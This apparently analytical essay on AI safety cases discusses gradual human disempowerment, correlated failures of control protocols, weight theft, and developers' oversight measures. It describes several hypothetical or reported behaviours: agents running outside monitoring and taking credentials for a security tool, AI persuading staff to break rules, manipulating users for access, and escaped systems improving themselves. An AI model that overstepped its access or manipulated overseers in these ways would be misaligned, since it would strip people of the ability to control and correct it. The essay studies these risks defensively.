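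Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger social protection than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over its companies, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and with different results. The expectation of powerful AI might even provoke a "social singularity", his term for a political upheaval that changes or stops the development of powerful AI before it arrives.

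These objections seriously weaken the claim that people will slide smoothly and everywhere into permanent disempowerment. They are less effective against the claim that delegation reduces people's influence, because much of the resistance Jedlička describes depends on that influence. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers. If AI can do their work, they can still protest and vote, but they have lost one of their strongest means of pressure. Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived.

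A simple model shows how both sides could be partly right. Let *L* be the percentage of an institution's essential work that still depends on people. Suppose delegation removes 3 percentage points a year, while resistance restores 5% of *L*, because people have more leverage when they do more of the work. The yearly change in *L* is then

0.05*L* − 3

At 80%, people gain one percentage point a year; at 60%, the two forces balance; and at 40%, people lose a point a year, with losses growing as their leverage shrinks. The numbers are invented, and real conflict is much less regular. Jedlička points out that a revolt can come without warning after years of apparent calm, and a large enough one could push *L* back above 60%. But if leverage works at all like this, the timing of resistance matters a great deal, and past successes are weaker evidence that people could resist successfully after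 most of the work had gone.

Jedlička accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment much like that in the gradual scenario he criticizes, and that events might follow that scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He also warns against assuming that societies will escape this time because they have escaped before. He uses historical comparisons to widen the range of futures people consider, and he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues seem to have published a reply.

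### Who would still be in charge?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that its author describes as very rough, also objects that even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own companies and could have AI invest their money. Governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and these leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. The author finds stories of gradual disempowerment convincing only if they involve misaligned AI or leave a small group of people with most of the power, and guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

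Kulveit answers some objections of this kind in a personal essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. When he says that people might lose economic power, he is often told that the state will redistribute wealth. When he asks why the state would keep doing so, people appeal to democracy or culture. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but all of these institutions would come to need people less at the same time. A shareholder's claim to a company's profits, for example, has value only to the extent that the state is willing to enforce it.

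He also questions whose wishes a well-aligned AI system would follow. Companies and governments build the most capable systems, which will probably serve those organizations' interests. These can differ from the interests of the public and even of the people nominally in charge, since formal authority can outlast real power. British officials, for example, still collect taxes in the King's name, though the King doesn't decide how to spend them. But this example also partly supports Jedlička, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution rather than by failing to notice it slipping away.

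The essay's objection is strongest against the claim that everyone would lose power. Kulveit's reply explains why leaders might find it hard to direct their own institutions, but it doesn't show that they would fail to protect themselves when they had excellent advice and every reason to cooperate. Whether leaders keep their power may make little practical difference to most people. A claimant with no influence over the benefits agency is no better off because a few executives still have some. The essay accepts that markets and cultural change could concentrate power in this way without anyone setting out to seize it.

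### Losing influence for a time and losing it for good

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests that people could deal with the problem as it emerges, because they would have time to study it and powerful AI to help. That depends on whether they can still recover lost influence when they decide to act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to extinction, collapse or disempowerment, distinguishes how much influence people have from their chance of keeping or regaining it.

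They represent the influence people have at time *t* as a number between 0 and 1, H(t), where 0 means no meaningful influence. They then define

Q = P(people avoid permanent loss of influence | F)

where F is a hazardous process such as the steady delegation of decisions to AI. A low H means that people have little influence now. A low Q means that the loss is likely to be permanent. H has no agreed scale and nobody has estimated Q, so the symbols serve to keep the two claims apart.

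Suppose each experienced caseworker at the agency can train two newcomers in two years, and nobody leaves in the meantime. If training starts after ten years, the 39 remaining caseworkers would grow to 117 in two years and 351 in four, more than the original 200. If the agency waited 24 years, only about four would remain, and rebuilding would take eight years. H is low in both cases because the AI system makes nearly all the decisions, but recovery is much easier after ten years than after 24. Even an agency with no experienced caseworkers might hire teachers from another country. The loss would be permanent only if there were no realistic way to rebuild, using people from inside the agency or elsewhere.

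Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that delegating a great deal doesn't show that people have lost control for good. People often delegate decisions and can still change the rules, replace whoever decides, or take the decisions back. They don't need to supervise every action to have meaningful influence. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why all of these options would disappear, and so far Kulveit and colleagues have offered reasons to worry about this more than evidence that it would happen.

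Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that an estimate of total existential risk must include outcomes that occur without a sudden catastrophe first. Likewise, a control protocol's bound on total risk covers gradual disempowerment only if the catastrophe, C, includes slow losses as well as sudden disasters.

### What could keep people in charge

Safeguards on a single AI system don't address this risk, because they test whether the system behaves acceptably in its job. In the agency, monitoring would confirm that the system applied the rules, and restricted affordances would keep it from reading files it didn't need. Neither would reveal that the agency could no longer do the job without the system. Better alignment could even speed up the loss of human influence by making delegation more attractive. Existing proposals for stopping gradual disempowerment are partial. Kulveit and colleagues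 say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

One response is to measure human influence. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the research priorities of Kulveit and colleagues include distinguishing useful assistance from harmful displacement, finding the point at which influence becomes critically weak, and testing which interventions work. The concept still needs a clear formal definition, even for military AI alone. People also may not detect the decline until they have given up their authority, and obvious measures can mislead. If caseworkers overrule 1% of an AI system's drafts, the drafts may be excellent or the caseworkers may not be reading them.

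The agency would learn more by having people decide some claims without seeing the draft, and this would also preserve their skills. Forty caseworkers could decide a randomly chosen fifth of the claims, or 20,000 a year. The agency could compare their decisions with the system's, and a shift towards stricter evidence rules would show up as a growing difference. It would also have enough experienced people to rebuild a staff of 200 within four years. However, the agency would have to pay 40 salaries and one claimant in five would wait longer, so a finance ministry looking for savings would be tempted to cut these jobs.

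*AI Debris* (2026) warns that an organization's abilities don't return automatically when it removes an AI system. The organization may lack skilled staff, unwritten knowledge and confidence in its own judgement. Waiting until something goes wrong would therefore be risky, though cheaper. The agency has to be able to reverse decisions in practice as well as in law. For that it would need records that people can read, a contract that lets it leave its supplier, and appeals officers who work from the original file. It could also switch the system off for a week each year to find out what its staff can still do without it.

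Limits on delegation are harder to design. A law requiring a person to decide every claim would bring back the long waits, and that person might just sign each draft. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people are often selfish or incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could itself be a grave mistake. This is a good argument for letting AI decide many ordinary claims, but a weaker one for letting it decide appeals or change the eligibility rules, because people could use those decisions to discover and correct a mistake about how well aligned the system is. Limits in one country or company also do little about competition from others, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those who give in to the pressure to use AI to eventually displace those who resist it.

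AI could also strengthen people's influence. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) observes that legislators and others who oversee government agencies often lack the time and expertise to judge an agency's decisions, so they check whether it followed the required procedure. AI could help them examine the decisions directly, and make it easier for the public to comment on proposed rules or challenge a ruling. A legislator's staff could use AI to search all 100,000 of the agency's decisions for signs that it had become stricter, which no caseworker could do by hand. Because the staff would be relying on AI to check AI, they would want a tool from a different supplier and some caseworkers who could confirm its findings.

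## How the failures combine and what a full safety argument needs

The five conditions a control protocol depends on can fail one at a time, but one failure often makes another more likely. An overseer who trusts an AI system too much may grant it access that it can use to start agents outside the developer's monitoring. If reviewers are also overworked, those agents may go unnoticed for weeks. A developer who estimates the chance of each failure assuming the other conditions hold will get some estimates wrong.

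### When one failure brings on another

Suppose that in a given year an AI system has a 1% chance of persuading a key employee to break the rules, and that there is also a 1% chance of somebody stealing the weights. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01%. But the employee may be one of the people who guard the weights. If persuading her raises the chance of theft to 30%, the chance of both becomes

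0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003

or 0.3%, which is thirty times higher.

If theft keeps its 1% chance when nobody has persuaded her, the chance that at least one of the two happens is 1.99% in both cases. But the link makes it much more likely that both happen, and it raises the overall chance of theft to 1.29% (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0129). A security team that tested its defences only with loyal staff would report a 1% chance of theft.

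The same arithmetic affects the upper bound on total risk. Adding the corrected figures for persuasion and theft gives a bound of 2.29%, but the true risk is lower because this sum double-counts the 0.3% of cases in which both happen. The more often failures coincide, the further the true risk falls below the bound. However, the bound is valid only if each figure already accounts for the other failures.

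Double failures matter most to a developer that relies on several layers of defence to catch what any one layer misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that ten safety techniques whose failures are perfectly correlated protect no better than one. It concludes that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails for different reasons from the others, even if it fails more often.

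For example, if a monitor misses 10% of harmful changes, adding a second monitor that misses only 5%, all of which the first also misses, would leave 5% uncaught. Adding a cruder check instead, one that misses 20% independently of the first monitor, would leave only 2%.

### How the routes connect

A rogue internal deployment could lead to the loss of the weights. Clymer and colleagues suggest that agents running without authorization might use the developer's computing power to try to get their own software out. They add that an escaped system might continue improving itself for months or years, so the damage from a theft could keep growing. In OpenAI's July case, agents inside the research cluster also obtained credentials for a security monitoring tool, so unauthorized access and weakened monitoring can occur together.

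A dishonest leader can break several conditions without any technical skill. The same person may decide how many reviewers to hire, who can access the weights and which alerts to investigate. Someone planning to misuse a model would have reasons to change all three, and could describe each change as a way to save money.

Failures can also spread through a shared model. If a company uses one model to write code, grade its successor during training and review other agents' work, a flaw in that model affects all three jobs. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants its training process to make it easy to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that staff can remove the effects. Without a record of these uses, a company could withdraw a misaligned model but keep training other models on its outputs.

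### How each defence affects each condition

A defence that protects one condition can also weaken another. The entries in the table below are judgements, not measurements. "Partly" means a defence works against only some of the people or systems that could break the condition, and "mixed" means it helps in one way and harms in another.

| Condition | Security | Separation of duties | Outside audit | Limits on scale | Training for alignment | Monitoring |
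|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers judge soundly | No effect | Helps | Helps | Helps | Mixed | Helps |
| The weights stay in place | Helps | Helps | Mixed | Helps | Partly | Partly |
| No copy runs outside the protocol | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Partly |
| Authorized people do not intend harm | Mixed | Helps | Helps | No effect | Mixed | Partly |
| Review keeps pace with use | Harms | Harms | Helps | Helps | Mixed | Mixed |

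Separation of duties slows review because two people have to read what one read before, and security slows it because fewer people have clearance. Limits on scale indirectly help protect the weights. Serving fewer users requires less outgoing data, so the developer can set a tighter cap on it.

Alignment training has the most mixed effects. A model with good aims has no reason to manipulate its overseers, but its good record may lead them to stop checking its work, and may lead managers to give it more work than anyone can review. If the training makes the model obedient, the model will help a corrupt leader as much as an honest one, although training it to refuse a few extreme orders reduces that risk.

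Outside audits and limits on scale do well in the table, but that alone doesn't justify putting them first. The quality of an audit is limited by the auditors' access, and limiting scale is expensive for a company with competitors.

### Secrecy and scrutiny

A developer protects its weights and know-how partly by limiting how many people have access to them. Those people are also the most likely to notice if a leader misuses the model, so cutting the access list to reduce the risk of theft can also make such misuse harder to detect.

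As an invented example, let each person on the list have a 0.1% chance per year of leaking or stealing something vital, and a 20% chance of noticing and reporting serious misuse by a leader. If *n* people act independently, then

P(leak) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

P(nobody reports misuse) = 0.8ⁿ

With five people on the list, the chance of a leak is 0.5%, but misuse would go unreported 33% of the time. With 20 people, the chance of a leak is 2.0%, and misuse would go unreported 1.2% of the time. With 100, the chance of a leak rises to 9.5%, but misuse is only slightly more likely to be reported. On these numbers, a list of five is too short unless a leak would be far worse than misuse by a leader.

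The calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to report misuse, and a company can break that assumption by frightening everyone at once. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI says it did not fire them for raising safety concerns, and they say they never shared confidential information outside the company. One of them says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. If fear cut each person's chance of reporting misuse from 20% to 2%, misuse would go unreported 67% of the time even with 20 people on the list.

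OpenAI has reason to worry about espionage. It fired three safety researchers only weeks after the arrest of a person accused of bugging sensitive discussions in its meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

Developers are trying to give outsiders access without revealing their secrets. Anthropic's agreement to embed METR staff, for example, lets employees withhold some categories of information, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. But the researchers whom OpenAI fired had warned about new architectures that could make a model harder to understand, so the design that a rival would most like to steal may also determine whether monitoring works. Auditors could partly get around this by testing how readable a model's reasoning is without seeing the design.

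OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Its terms with Apollo Research let it ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. These terms are a sensible compromise for research into misaligned models. But the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, so they would do little to expose a leader who broke those commitments.

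The conflict is easier to manage if the developer asks what each auditor needs to see. An auditor investigating leaders' conduct needs records of who gave and approved each instruction and who changed the safeguards, but not the weights or architectural details. The developer could show those records to an outsider with little risk of losing a model, though they might embarrass the company.

### Reviewers that are themselves AI systems

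Automated review saves people from reading thousands of routine changes, but it adds a risk, because a reviewer that reads everything and can stop other agents' work is itself a privileged AI system. An intruder, a dishonest manager or another AI system could hide a great deal by gaining control of it.

Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. This is stricter than a ban on letting AI approve code, because safety evidence includes the test results and incident reports that people use to make larger decisions. A developer could let the automated reviewer pause work and refer it to people, but not approve the most dangerous changes or edit its own instructions. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express. Investigators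 would then still have the transcripts as evidence if the reviewer failed.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

A safety case should cover all these considerations, and developers have started to write parts of one. In September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the case is complete, another member of the team writes a dissent report on any flaws in it, with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. A newly found problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, must trigger a plan for pausing every run it affects.

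The alert rule is well designed. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. Overworked staff therefore slow the training down, whereas in an ordinary review queue they might let work through without reading it.

The vetoes are not fully independent of one another, because everyone who holds one is a senior leader at the same company. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would extend them to the board and to ordinary technical staff so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. The guidelines don't cover deployment, but OpenAI wrote in November that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release.

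### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

In their loss-of-control playbook, Stix and colleagues start from the position that nobody yet understands well enough how a model's abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control. They therefore concentrate on three things that people can adjust from outside: the system's deployment context (its intended use and surroundings), its affordances, and its permissions.

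A company could apply the method to its billing agent in an afternoon. It would first decide whether handling payments is a high-stakes use and which other systems a failure could spread to. It would then ask whether the agent needs a connection to the live customer database, and list everything else the agent could do with that connection. If the agent needs the connection, the company might give it read-only access. Stix and colleagues also want companies to prepare for advanced systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access, which is one way an overseer's judgement can fail.

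The method works only if whoever sets the permissions means well. It also does less about agents already running without authorization, since nobody granted their permissions. Stix and colleagues explicitly leave human disempowerment out of their study.

### Analysing people and machines together

Barrett and colleagues borrow their hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), from safety-critical industries. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws the control structure, showing who directs whom and what information comes back. Next, the analyst identifies control actions that would be unsafe and works out what could cause them.

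For the billing program, one loss would be customers' money, and one hazard would be faulty payment code running live. The engineer controls the agent by approving or rejecting its changes, and she learns about their effects from tests, monitor alerts and complaints. An unsafe action would be approving a change before the alert about it reached her. Customers could then lose money because the alert was late, even if the agent followed its instructions, the monitor detected the fault and the engineer met her deadline.

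The drawing also helps identify protections that could fail together. If lines run from one manager to the engineer, the agent's permissions and the list of people who receive alerts, that manager can disable three protections at once. Testing each protection separately would probably miss this.

Barrett and colleagues have so far studied one simple kind of control system. Their work does not yet fully cover groups of agents, systems that change their own training, or arrangements with no single controller, the settings where developers now most need help. The work also doesn't address alignment or whether anyone should train more capable systems.

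| Condition | OpenAI's training guidelines | Loss-of-control playbook | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers judge soundly | Partly, through dissent reports and vetoes | Yes, including manipulation to gain access | Yes, by mapping what each overseer knows and when |
| The weights stay in place | Partly, by containing the model | Partly, by limiting what the model can reach | Possibly, since the method extends to security |
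| No copy runs outside the protocol | Partly, during training | Partly, by keeping access narrow beforehand | Little so far, because it does not yet cover many agents |
| Authorized people do not intend harm | Partly, through vetoes and audits | No | Partly, by showing who controls several checks |
| Review keeps pace with use | Yes for urgent alerts | Partly, but not over the long run | Yes, through delays and gradual loss of control |

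### A safety case for the whole organization

Combining the three approaches would still leave the condition about authorized people poorly covered, along with the connections between failures. A safety case for the whole organization would need to contain at least the following:

- A claim about the total risk over a stated period, covering training, internal use and release, and including slow losses of human influence as well as sudden disasters.
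- For each of the five conditions, the reasons for expecting it to hold, the evidence for them, and the name of the person responsible.
- For each pair of conditions, an estimate of how much likelier the second failure becomes once the first has happened. Five conditions make 20 such pairs if the order matters, though many will need only a sentence.
- A list of single causes that could break several conditions at once, such as one leader, one model or one deadline.
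- The harm that each defence does to the others, such as the reviewers a company loses when it shortens an access list.
- The events that would invalidate the case, how soon the company would learn of them, and who could then stop the work.

Honest evidence about authorized people is the hardest to obtain, because the leaders under examination usually commission the safety case and can dismiss whoever writes it. Someone outside their control should write that part, or at least check it. Kasirzadeh argued in 2024 that developers also need to be accountable for rating a dangerous model as safe. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines make responsibility for the safety case part of senior leaders' performance reviews. This gives leaders a personal reason to take care, but it gives outsiders little assurance if other leaders conduct the reviews.

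Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes letting public authorities block a model's release, training or internal use when it poses an unacceptable risk, according to マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A regulator with that power could reject a safety case that did not cover the company's own leaders.

A case that looks complete could still omit a danger that nobody had imagined. In his comments on OpenAI's guidelines, thezvi worries about the habit of enumerating risks. The bound on total risk leaves no logical gap, but an unforeseen route that left all five conditions intact would count as covered risk even though control evaluators would not have tested for it. The company should therefore add an allowance for unknown routes and explain how it chose the figure.

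### What should come first

Developers can't strengthen everything at once, and people who agree on the list of dangers still disagree about where to begin.

The best reason to start with misaligned systems is that agents already act outside their developers' intentions, as the break-ins of 2026 showed, and companies know how to respond. A developer can extend monitoring to its experiments within weeks, and it can limit what a model can reach without first working out why the model misbehaves.

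One argument for putting security first is that it takes a long time to build and a stolen copy of a model cannot be recalled. A company that waits until it is sure it needs stronger security will start too late.

The argument for addressing misuse by powerful people first is that reducing other risks can make this one worse. An obedient, well-secured model that rivals cannot copy would be more useful to someone planning a coup than an unreliable one that is easy to steal. Leaders also control the budget for every other defence. The evidence for this risk is weaker than for the others because it consists mostly of arguments about what leaders could do.

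Those who would work on alignment first can reply that a model's good aims still affect a copy that no monitor can see, while external safeguards work only within the system they guard. But someone who steals the model may be able to train those aims away. thezvi also argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that even if researchers solved alignment, competition would still push people to give AI systems more and more authority.

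Developers can use the argument about correlated failures to choose between these priorities. A company with three good monitors and no check on its chief executive should add that check before a fourth monitor, even if it considers a misaligned model the greater danger, because the fourth monitor would probably miss much of what the first three miss. A company with honest governance but poor security should choose differently, so there may be no single order that suits every developer.

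Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to improve both the security of the weights and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of the delay, which he calls substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. マイナビニュース reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will try going 14 days without using that model for research meant to make the next one more capable, which gives people time to study it.

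In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers even the best practice that Anthropic promotes woefully inadequate. If he is right, whether a company should be building its next model yet matters more than the order in which it improves its defences.

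A delay gives engineers time to improve security and alignment, but it does not by itself restrain a company's leaders. Restraining them would require changing who can approve, inspect and refuse. Some of these changes need no new chips or breakthroughs in alignment research. For example, a company can appoint an approver whom its chief executive cannot dismiss, as long as the chief executive and board agree to it.
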